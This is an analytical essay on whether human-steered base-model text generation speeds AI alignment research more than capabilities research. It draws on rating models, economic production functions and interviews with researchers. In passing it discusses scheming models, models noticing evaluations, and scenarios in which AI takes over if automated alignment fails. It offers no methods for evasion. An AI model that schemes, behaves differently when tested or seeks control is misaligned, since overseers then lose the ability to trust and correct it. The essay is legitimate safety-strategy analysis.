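Wehner's ratings for compute support the view that alignment gains more. Safety research averages about 8.1 and capabilities research about 4.5, because a shortage of chips holds safety researchers back less. Capabilities research scores higher on feedback quality, by a slightly larger margin of about 7.5 to 3.4. The two factors have the same weight, so they almost cancel out, and most of capabilities research's remaining lead comes from insight, scheming and company incentive.

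Scheming matters less for a tool like Loom because a person chooses every step and the base model hasn't been trained to pursue goals of its own. Company incentives also matter less, since a researcher can use the interface without waiting for a company to automate the field. Leaving out both factors reduces the capabilities lead to 0.66. That probably understates the lead a little, because companies still decide which models exist and who can use them.

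Wehner's insight factor assumes that AI is better at engineering than at ideas. Human-steered text generation is supposed to be good at ideas and does no engineering, so the areas that depend most on insight should gain most from it, and the ratings should be reversed. Subtracting each rating from 11 changes alignment theory's from 1.50 to 9.50 and the rating for generating training data from 8.86 to 2.14.

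| Version of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Wehner's seven factors | Capabilities lead by 1.24 |
| Without scheming and company incentive | Capabilities lead by 0.66 |
| Also without the insight factor | Capabilities lead by 0.30 |
| Without scheming and company incentive, insight reversed | Safety leads by 0.18 |
| All seven factors, insight reversed | Capabilities lead by 0.49 |

Reversing the insight ratings and removing the other two factors puts alignment ahead by about 0.18. The lead is nearly the same, 0.22, if only interpretability, alignment theory and scalable oversight count as alignment research. Alignment theory rises from last to fourth of ten, behind efficiency, agent scaffolding and interpretability.

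A lead of 0.18 is tiny for ratings as rough as these, and raising the weight of feedback quality from 2.5 to about 2.8 would eliminate it. There is good reason to raise it, because a method that produces a hundred continuations at a time strains a field's ability to check ideas more than a method that produces one. But if long tasks make capabilities research harder to evaluate, as Wehner's reader expected, alignment could lead even without the reversal. For that to happen in the version without scheming and company incentive, the average feedback rating for capabilities would have to fall from 7.5 to about 5.5.

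Still, no other change in the table puts alignment ahead. Dropping the insight factor, which treats the tool as equally good at ideas and engineering, leaves capabilities research in front. On Wehner's ratings, the verdict therefore depends on whether the tool supplies good ideas that the people steering it can recognise.

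## The view that no difference between the two can be relied on

Some people doubt that anyone can rely on a tool for producing ideas to favour either alignment or capabilities research, as supporters of the previous two views expect. Some think researchers in both fields lack much the same things, so whatever helps one group will help the other. Others grant that alignment might gain more, but think it could still lose because the advantage is too small or uses up time that the field needs.

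### What both fields lack

Some safety researchers hope to make AI systems good at the skills alignment research needs before the systems reach more dangerous levels of ability. Greenblatt and Stastny propose this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, also houses a project to improve how language models reason about questions with no known right answer to check against, such as those in philosophy. The project relies on elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model, for example through better prompts. Loom is also a form of elicitation, since it changes how a person uses a base model without changing the model.

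In 2026 a critic of such plans argued that the weaknesses that make current AI systems worse at alignment research also make them worse at capabilities research. The systems are bad at working out what to believe, handle messy conceptual questions badly, and are unreliable on tasks without a known right answer. Capabilities research includes such tasks too. For example, someone deciding which of two training methods should get a month of a company's chips has no right answer to consult. The critic accepts that alignment probably needs more conceptual breakthroughs, but expects that improving these skills would speed up capabilities research too.

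The critic doubts that a developer could avoid this by improving only a narrow skill, because such improvements tend to spread. The critic's first example is that training models on logic problems also raised their scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The second is the prompt "let's think step by step", which looks like a harmless way to make a model reflect, but helped with many kinds of problem and later inspired new ways of training models to reason. This is the chain-of-thought prompting that janus came across while using GPT-3.

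Two cases are not much evidence for a general tendency. Logic is close to mathematics, and it isn't clear that anybody tried to confine step-by-step reasoning to one subject. A better test would be to improve a model's analysis of philosophical arguments and see whether the model also got better at choosing machine learning experiments. The critic would reconsider if somebody showed that a narrow skill had improved in a language model without any mechanism that others could apply to other skills.

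A commenter on Leike's post about OpenAI's alignment plan reached a similar conclusion. The commenter was moderately enthusiastic about tools that help alignment researchers work faster, but thought they would do net harm if capabilities researchers had equal access to them. The commenter argued that machine learning advances through new concepts as well as scale, and that one of those concepts might produce the architecture that replaces the transformer. Leike had mentioned such an architecture only as a reason not to rely on past trends in compute. If the commenter is right, capabilities research can go for years with little apparent need for deep ideas and then gain enormously from one.

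Another commenter, in a different discussion, thought alignment and capabilities researchers also want to answer the same questions about a future AI system, including how it will learn, how it will extend concepts to new cases and what its architecture will be. The commenter compared this to nuclear fusion, where research on safety is inseparable from research on making fusion work. The comparison suits theories of how minds work better than some other alignment projects. For example, research on stopping models from noticing when they are being tested probably does little to make them more capable, and even the critic of Redwood's plan recommends it.

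Some philosophical skills may also be narrower than "conceptual reasoning". An alignment researcher might want to know whether two definitions of honesty give different answers in some strange case, which a capabilities researcher rarely needs to know. The critic grants that skill at philosophy is less likely to help automate AI research, and is probably quite useful for alignment. But the critic doubts whether anyone could improve only that skill, and worries that other people could then use the same technique to draw out reasoning that is more useful for capabilities research.

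Human-steered text generation has an advantage over training because it doesn't make any model better at anything. When a person asks a base model for forty strange cases about honesty, the model stays the same, and much of the specialised skill stays with the person who chooses among the cases. But a person could just as easily use the same interface to generate forty strange training methods. Only the user restricts the method to one purpose, so any advantage for alignment depends on who uses it.

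Mathematics is another skill that may favour alignment. In May 2026 another writer argued that AI help with theory benefits safety more than capabilities, and expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027. But the writer knew of almost nobody building the infrastructure to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics relevant to safety. Without that infrastructure, AI's mathematical ability would be of little use to alignment research, even if it favours the field in principle.

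People who want to improve such skills sometimes say their work is unlikely to help AI companies, which have spent billions on making AI agents more capable and have already found the easy improvements. They also tend to say that the skills are easy to improve because the companies have ignored them. The critic finds both claims hard to believe together. If the skills overlap with capabilities, an easy way to improve the skills would also improve capabilities, and the companies would have missed it.

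### Time that more researchers cannot replace

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of aligning advanced AI, argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that a project can help alignment more than capabilities and still do more harm than good. He thinks this is true of most projects that yield, for example, two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress.

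He imagines that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide up 900 of these, so 180 people could do them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Researchers can work on all four chunks at once, so with enough people the whole job takes 25 years.

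If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If a project brings AGI forward by two years, they have only 24 years and fail, even if the project completed all 900 person-years of divisible work. The project would have done 90% of alignment research, counted in person-years, without shortening the part that determines when the research ends.

The differential speedup can mislead in the same way, because it compares one whole field with another. In Soares's example the speedup of the slowest chunk is what counts. If capabilities research becomes c times as fast and the slowest chunk of alignment becomes a times as fast, alignment finishes in time only if

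a/c ≥ L/T

where L is the original length of the chunk and T is the original time until AGI. With L = 25 and T = 26, the ratio must be at least 0.96. Suppose a tool speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 1.07, the figure from the earlier example. AGI then arrives after 24.3 years, and the tool has to speed up the slowest chunk by about 3% just to keep alignment on schedule. That is a low bar, but a tool that helps only with divisible work wouldn't clear it.

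It isn't clear which side of this line human-steered text generation falls on. Soares expects the slow work to be mostly theoretical. He doubts that anyone could have arrived at something like general relativity without withdrawing for years to rebuild the relevant concepts. He also thinks fields often advance by training a new generation in a slightly wrong framework, and then someone young enough to see the problem afresh replaces it. A model that offers unfamiliar framings might shorten the first kind of delay, but it would probably do less for the second, because people still need years to learn a framework well enough to see what is wrong with it.

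In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus suggest that parallel thinking might be safer to give a language model, because serial thinking seems to require a lot of agency. They also expect parallel thinking to be easier to scale up where human input isn't the bottleneck. By Soares's reasoning, this could speed up work that was never holding the field back. The model might still help if a person did the serial thinking and used its many suggestions to reach the next step sooner.

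Soares calls his example simplified, and its force depends largely on placing AGI one year after the slowest chunk ends. In the example, alignment would still succeed after losing two years if AGI were 40 years away, and it would fail either way if AGI were 20 years away. One commenter asked Soares for numbers, since almost anything people do affects when AGI arrives and other effects may matter more. Another asked whether building AGI has slow chunks of its own. If it does, a tool that speeds up only divisible work in both fields would hardly bring AGI closer, and the two-for-one trade would be much safer.

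People also disagree about whether alignment is unusually hard to divide. Answers to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* trace the claim to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, and note that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject it. One commenter on Soares's post objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can usually divide their work, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows in principle what solving it would involve, but that many engineers could work within a framework once researchers had one. If that is right, the lack of a framework explains both why alignment is hard to divide and why it is said to be short of ideas, and a tool that produced a good framework would be worth far more than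 the hours it saved.

Christiano also doubts that speeding up AI now would bring dangerous systems closer by the same amount of time. Progress depends partly on investment, chips, training new researchers and building products, all of which take time. In 2023 he thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the most dangerous systems only half a year closer, because later progress would be slower. He also thinks safety researchers can do much more useful work when dangerous systems are near. If a year of their work then is worth twice as much as an earlier year, the half year gained later would make up for the early year lost.

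Christiano still thought that faster progress was probably net negative by then, though less so than it seems. His calculation doesn't help work that takes 25 years regardless, because that work still loses half a year. Some other safety work also depends on calendar time. Campaigners for a pause in AI development need time to persuade people, and engineers need time to develop ways to verify how others use their chips. The critic of Redwood's plan adds that better AI wouldn't necessarily favour the campaigners, since the companies would have the best models and could use them to argue against a pause.

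### Five per cent against ninety-five

An advantage for alignment may also be too small to make up for the difference in size between the fields. Greenblatt gives the example of a company that devotes 5% of its resources to alignment, not counting any safety work it does for commercial reasons. If the other 95% went to capabilities, each unit of resources devoted to alignment would have to achieve 95/5 = 19 times as much for alignment to match capabilities overall.

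Equal effort matters only if the two jobs are equally large. Suppose resources turn into progress at a constant rate. Let W_A be the work alignment still needs, W_C the work capabilities researchers still have to do before their systems become dangerous, and D the differential speedup in alignment's favour. Alignment finishes first if

W_A/W_C ≤ D × 5/95

| Differential speedup (D) | Alignment's share of total effective effort | Largest alignment job that finishes in time, relative to the capabilities job |
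|---|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 5% | 5% |
| 1.56 (the earlier example) | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 21% | 26% |
| 19 | 50% | 100% |

The earlier example already used assumptions that favored alignment, and even there the speedup of 1.56 changes the outcome only if the alignment job is between about 5% and 8% as large as the capabilities job. Alignment would succeed without the speedup if the job were smaller, and would fail even with it if the job were larger. The company could help alignment more by raising its share from 5% to 10%, which would more than double alignment effort relative to capabilities effort.

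Another critic, who disagrees with Greenblatt about automating alignment research, thinks alignment is at least as hard as capabilities. This makes W_A/W_C in the formula at least 1, so D would have to be at least 19. Greenblatt expects a shortage of compute to slow capabilities research more, but this critic thinks the difference would have to be at least several orders of magnitude to offset alignment's smaller budget and greater difficulty. Since the budget accounts for a factor of only 19, most of that required difference must come from the critic's belief that alignment is much harder.

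Diminishing returns would help alignment, because the last billion dollars spent on a large field usually achieves less than the first billion spent on a small one. If progress rose with the square root of resources, 19 times the resources would yield only about 4.4 times the progress, so alignment could match capabilities with a 4.4-fold advantage. The square root is only an illustration, and even this advantage is far larger than those in the earlier examples.

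Greenblatt replies that alignment may not need to match capabilities, as long as it keeps pace. He gives what he calls a "really stupid guess" about how much work this would take, starting when AI systems become just good enough for people to hand all safety research over to them. If more than 100,000 copies can then do the equivalent of 20 successive years of work before AI becomes much more capable, he guesses that they will have found a solution that keeps working. Otherwise, he guesses, AI takes over. He considers this somewhat more pessimistic than his real view. The target is a fixed amount of work, so a company could reach it while spending far more on capabilities. If the systems also thought faster than people, they could do 20 successive years of work in much less than 20 years, which would shorten Soares's slow chunks too.

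A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* calls a similar idea "alignment escape velocity". On this view, researchers need methods good enough for current systems, and don't yet need a theory that works for every possible AI. Current systems then help find methods for the next generation before anyone builds it. The commenter expects that in practice this would require companies to agree not to build systems more powerful than they can align.

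The second critic rejects the idea of keeping pace, mainly because they think partial alignment is worthless. On this view, an AI system either has human values as its main goal or is opposed to people, and making it somewhat friendlier changes nothing once it is powerful enough to take over. The critic also gives about a 70% chance that any system able to solve alignment could also defeat humanity. Greenblatt doesn't ask for a full match with human values, only for systems that aren't scheming and that robustly try to do what people intend, even on tasks that are hard to check. Keeping pace makes sense if such systems are possible, because alignment could then progress in stages instead of only when somebody solves the whole problem.

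Both accept that handing research over to seriously misaligned systems would be disastrous, so the work people do beforehand matters a great deal. Human-steered text generation could help people align the first systems they hand research over to, but they would still need time and money. Carlsmith counts a shortage of either among the extremely serious ways automated alignment research could fail, and offers no solution beyond putting in the work.

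### Keeping a useful tool within one field

If a tool helps both fields, alignment researchers can still gain an advantage by being the only ones who use it, but the history of alignment methods suggests that this would be hard to maintain. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on human ratings, is the standard example of alignment work that also advanced capabilities, because it helped OpenAI turn text predictors into popular products. Christiano has argued that others were likely to do something similar soon anyway. That may excuse the method's developers, but it also suggests that secrecy wouldn't have kept the method out of capabilities research for long.

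Chain-of-thought prompting is a closer comparison. Some alignment researchers think that the delay before it spread beyond janus and other AI Dungeon users drastically slowed AI progress. Christiano disagrees and thinks that the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, that researchers at AI companies had already discussed it many times, and that the delay had almost no effect.

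Kees and janus expect the same of the restrictions they propose for their own tools, and a simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away, a tool makes research in either field s times as fast, and alignment researchers keep it to themselves for k years before everyone gets it. Measured at their old pace, the alignment work they complete in time is

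10 + k(s − 1) years

During the k years of secrecy, they do sk years' worth of work. After that both fields speed up equally, so they do only the 10 − k years' worth they would have done anyway.

With a modest tool (s = 1.67) that stays secret for five years, alignment researchers complete about 13.4 years' worth of work. With a much better tool (s = 3) that leaks after one year, they complete only 12. The better tool also takes away far more of the time that Soares wants to protect, because the dangerous systems arrive after four years instead of eight.

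## What limits machine learning research: compute, experiments, engineering or ideas

The argument that Loom would help alignment research more starts from the claim that capabilities researchers are short of computing power, experiments and engineering, so extra ideas would add little. Economists and forecasters have studied the closely related question of how much faster AI would improve if research labour became abundant while the supply of chips stayed the same. Most treat ideas as one part of labour and don't measure them separately. Their work is still the best evidence on the claim, but it supports only part of it.

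### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Let K be the computing power a company uses for research, and L the labour of its researchers. If the elasticity of substitution is constant, the amount of research effort F is

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, while if σ is above 1, more of the other input can largely make up for the shortage. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

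For example, give the inputs equal weight (γ = 0.5), start with one unit of each, and raise labour tenfold while compute stays the same. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

So ten times the labour doesn't even double the output. With unlimited labour the second term would vanish, which leaves a ceiling of 1/0.5 = 2. With σ = 2.58, ρ is about 0.61, there is no ceiling, and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^0.61)^(1/0.61) ≈ 4.6

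| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

Forecasters mostly care about the right-hand columns, because they want to know what millions of AI researchers could achieve, but the left-hand columns are the relevant ones for Loom. Even a tool that doubled researchers' effective labour would raise research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 47% at σ = 2.58, a small difference for such different values of σ.

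For small increases, the weight on each input matters much more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company minimises its costs, 1% more of an input raises research effort by that input's share of spending times 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so 10% more labour would give about 3% more research effort. Replacing that share with the exponent of 0.55 that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt would give about 5%.

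### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from changes in prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. The more easily a company can use compute in place of people, the more it should increase its compute per employee in response. They found that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.58%, so σ is about 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

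Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, and those models keep growing. They calculated this number by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its models. If training takes 100 units of compute and the company has 300 units for research, it can run three experiments at full scale. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

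The same data can give such different answers because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves, the largest training run becomes ten times as big, and wages stay the same. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much. Suppose the company also spends a larger share of its budget on compute. If compute is the relevant input, the company is spending more on something that became cheaper, which makes sense if compute can replace people. If experiments are the relevant input, it is spending more on something that became more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without them.

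Random error doesn't explain the gap between the two estimates. Even after Whitfill and Wu allow for uncertainty in their data, one estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the other is more than two below. It is unclear which input to use. Whitfill and Wu point out that the data are better for compute. But they also point out that if compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it moved the estimate to the other side of 1.

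The data are weak. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and the wages come from a mix of financial statements, job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used each year.

The biggest problem is that companies rarely disclose their research compute. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that 1:3 ratio to every company in every year. But if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Their estimate of −0.10 is meant to compare two inputs, and they have assumed that one of them is constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed much over time.

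Both of them later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to estimate σ, but they wouldn't show how much more progress managers could make with better ideas and the same researchers and compute, which the case for Loom depends on.

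### Where the compute goes

Later estimates of how companies divide their compute don't fit the 1:3 ratio well. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes research from training, so Epoch AI added the two together and separately estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released.

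In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended this work to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs | Spending on everything else, per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
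| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Besides final training runs, AI companies use compute for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data and models they never release. Whitfill and Wu took their training figures from a list of published models, which mostly covers final training runs. They would therefore have assumed that OpenAI spent about 33 cents on research compute in 2024 for every dollar it spent on final training, while Epoch AI's figures suggest more than nine dollars. The gap in actual computation is probably smaller than the gap in spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

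The method uses only changes within each company, so an error would affect σ only if it grew or shrank from year to year. None of these estimates covers the same company for several years.

The spending figures somewhat support the idea that compute limits capabilities research. A company that spends billions of dollars on experiments evidently has many ideas to test. Denain and Wu say that frontier companies face many plausible research directions and have to spend heavily to find out which work at scale. But this also means most of the research budget goes to finding out which ideas are good, so anyone who could tell in advance would save a company a lot of money.

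### The case against a compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. A sceptic would say that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and that once they have made the experiments as efficient as possible, more labour won't help. Progress would then slow, because each discovery is harder to find than the last.

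Sceptics often support this with values of σ from other industries. A well-known estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. With equal weights, that would mean AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many brilliant AI researchers joined. Davidson reports that economists' estimates imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the current rate.

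He gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. Studies of other industries usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, but the argument about AI applies the same formula to changes of a thousandfold or more. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise in weeks.

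The estimates also leave out the effect of having better workers rather than more of them. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. This is only a guess from a small group, but it suggests that the quality of thinking matters a lot even when the number of chips stays the same.

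Davidson also objects that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same compute. If an algorithm needs half as much compute to reach a given level of ability, they can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these, because the largest training runs benefit equally.

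Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. He also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments now than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he says, algorithms should have improved more slowly over that time. If he is right about the trend, and it holds for Whitfill and Wu's four companies, then the number they assumed to be constant was falling.

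He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute would slow the early stages of the process only slightly but could greatly slow the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year without more hardware. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and that he might change his mind.

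### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Davidson's point about the past ten years depends on how fast algorithms improved. Researchers measure this by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. By a widely used estimate, language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace these gains to particular inventions. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most components improved efficiency by a factor of less than two. Their benefits also overlapped, so the combined gain was a factor of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions,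 the total gain at small scale was below a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues up to 2023 levels of compute, switching to the transformer made training about 350 times more efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that they could reconstruct.

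This is a problem for Davidson's argument. Algorithms may have seemed to improve steadily because companies kept training larger models, and the same few inventions save more compute on larger models. If so, past progress doesn't show that algorithms would have kept improving with a fixed supply of chips.

The extrapolation is very long, though. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by today's standards. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data and may not have found the best settings for the LSTM. Their study also ends in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Some researchers think most recent progress comes from data. If they are right, neither compute nor new algorithms is the main limit.

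These results partly support and partly weaken the claim that extra ideas would add little to capabilities research. Many ordinary ideas were worth little, and the two best reached their full value only with a lot of compute. But those two mattered far more than all the others that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and their value grew as companies bought more chips. A company with a great deal of compute may therefore gain very little from fifty more adjustments to the transformer but an enormous amount from a design that replaces it.

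The transformer would also have been easier to find without large computers than the new rule for dividing compute. The transformer already had a clear advantage in small experiments. The old and new rules give similar results at small scale and diverge only as models grow, so a researcher with a few chips would have had little reason to prefer the new one.

### What researchers say holds them back

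In 2024 Owen interviewed eight people for an hour each. Four had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. The rest worked on topics such as new architectures, interpretability and ways to improve models after their initial training.

The researchers formed hypotheses quickly but found implementation slow. One estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time. Another had spent at least a month programming different versions of one component, and thought that an AI system that could run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of the job. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses. One of them called the choice of topic "such high leverage" because a poor choice affects everything that follows.

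Only three of the eight researchers mentioned compute as a possible bottleneck, and they were talking about automation. They thought a company might prefer to use its spare chips to run experiments rather than AI agents. Researchers who worked on large experiments described running them as a significant challenge, while those who worked on small ones barely mentioned it as a separate task. So AI researchers' answers about what limits their research probably depend on the kind of work they do.

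Compute was much more prominent in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much labour, while the supply of chips kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the time needed to run experiments would then be the main constraint. One said it already was, because there was a backlog of experiments.

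| Researcher | Progress with 900 times the labour | Speedup of experiments from better design | Speedup from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4–5 years | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | Some, but less than from removing all bugs | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3–4 years | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster |
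| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1–2 years | 10–15% | 15–20% |

These answers correspond to progress about 2 to 20 times as fast as normal. With equal weights in the production function, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour means σ is about 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup means σ is about 0.93. All five therefore expected compute to limit research, but they disagreed about how much.

The estimates are rough, and some are inconsistent. Researcher 5 expected five to ten times the usual pace over ten years, but their estimated gains from better design, smaller experiments, fewer bugs and better use of resources multiply to only about 1.5. Forethought found its interviewees through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent people who expect fast progress in AI.

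Both sets of interviews are also more than two years old, and AI has since taken over much of the coding that Owen's interviewees spent their time on. That should make engineering less of a bottleneck. Researchers can test their existing ideas sooner, and may then have to wait for compute or better ideas.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, thinks the field is short of ideas. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "there are more companies than ideas by quite a bit". In his account, researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but couldn't demonstrate them without larger computers. From about 2020 to 2025, companies had a reliable recipe for turning compute and data into better models, so they all did much the same thing. Now they have huge computers, and he doesn't expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything.

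Sutskever agrees that building the best system takes a lot of compute, but he doubts that testing a new idea does. AlexNet, the 2012 image recogniser that started the current wave of AI, used two graphics chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper each used at most 64, which he estimates is equivalent to about two of today's chips.

Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute. He asked how a company with 50 different ideas would know which is the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company has more compute for research than one would expect from its budget, because larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. He added that showing that a really different approach works doesn't require the largest possible experiment.

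Sutskever has an interest in believing this, since his company had raised $3 billion while OpenAI was spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. His examples are also all successes, and Patel had asked how to tell successes from failures. Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments support Sutskever about the transformer, but the other invention they tested is a good example of the problem Patel raised.

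Sutskever's remark doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's report that its staff had more ideas than the company could pursue, because a company can have hundreds of ideas for improving its current method but none for replacing it. More ideas for improving the current method would only add to those the company can't pursue.

### Good ideas save compute

The simple argument treats ideas and compute as separate inputs, so that if compute is scarce, more ideas can't help much. But researchers use ideas to decide what to do with compute. The progress a group makes in a month is roughly

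(C/c) × q × v

where C is the available compute, c the compute each experiment needs, q the share of experiments that lead to an improvement, and v the average value of an improvement. If its researchers choose better and twice as many experiments succeed, they make as much progress as they would have made with twice the chips. They could get the same benefit by designing experiments that answer the same questions with half the compute.

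If the chips are already busy, an assistant that proposes a thousand more experiments of the usual quality adds nothing. Better ideas still help, because they act like extra compute. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, unlimited labour raises output to a ceiling of 2. If researchers then get twice as much out of each unit of compute, the ceiling rises to 4. Better choices of experiment therefore help most where compute is scarcest.

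OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute other than final training runs. If better choices of experiments had made that compute 20% more productive, the gain would have been worth about $900 million. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Much of that compute is for serving customers, but the value of choosing experiments well has probably risen too.

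Companies that follow the leaders can often learn which ideas worked elsewhere, so they should need fewer experiments and be able to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu found that this share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI, which fits the prediction. Z.ai, at 12.3%, doesn't clearly fit it. They consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

Nobody knows how much researchers could still gain by designing better experiments. Two of Forethought's interviewees put the gain at 15% or less, while two others thought experiments could go at least twice as fast. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better they could do. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that better researchers would run more of these.

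That disagreement matters for human-steered text generation, which directly provides more ideas but not necessarily better ones. Suppose a group can test only one idea, and the value of ideas follows a bell curve. If its researchers can always pick out the best candidate, the best of 10 ideas is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 better, so having ten times as many ideas gains them about one standard deviation. They gain half as much if the correlation between how good an idea seems and how good it is is only 0.5, and nothing if they can't tell good ideas from bad.

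The gain is much larger if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. If ideas ten times as valuable are a hundred times as rare, the best of 100 ideas is worth about three times as much as the best of 10. Two inventions account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, which suggests that the value of ideas in machine learning may be distributed more like this than like a bell curve. In that case, a capabilities researcher with Loom and good judgement could gain a lot, even if all their compute were already in use.

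## Whether alignment research is short of ideas

The case for Loom also assumes that a shortage of good ideas limits alignment research. People usually support this by calling the field pre-paradigmatic, but a field can lack a paradigm and still have plenty of ideas. Much of what alignment researchers do is also ordinary engineering.

### What "pre-paradigmatic" claims

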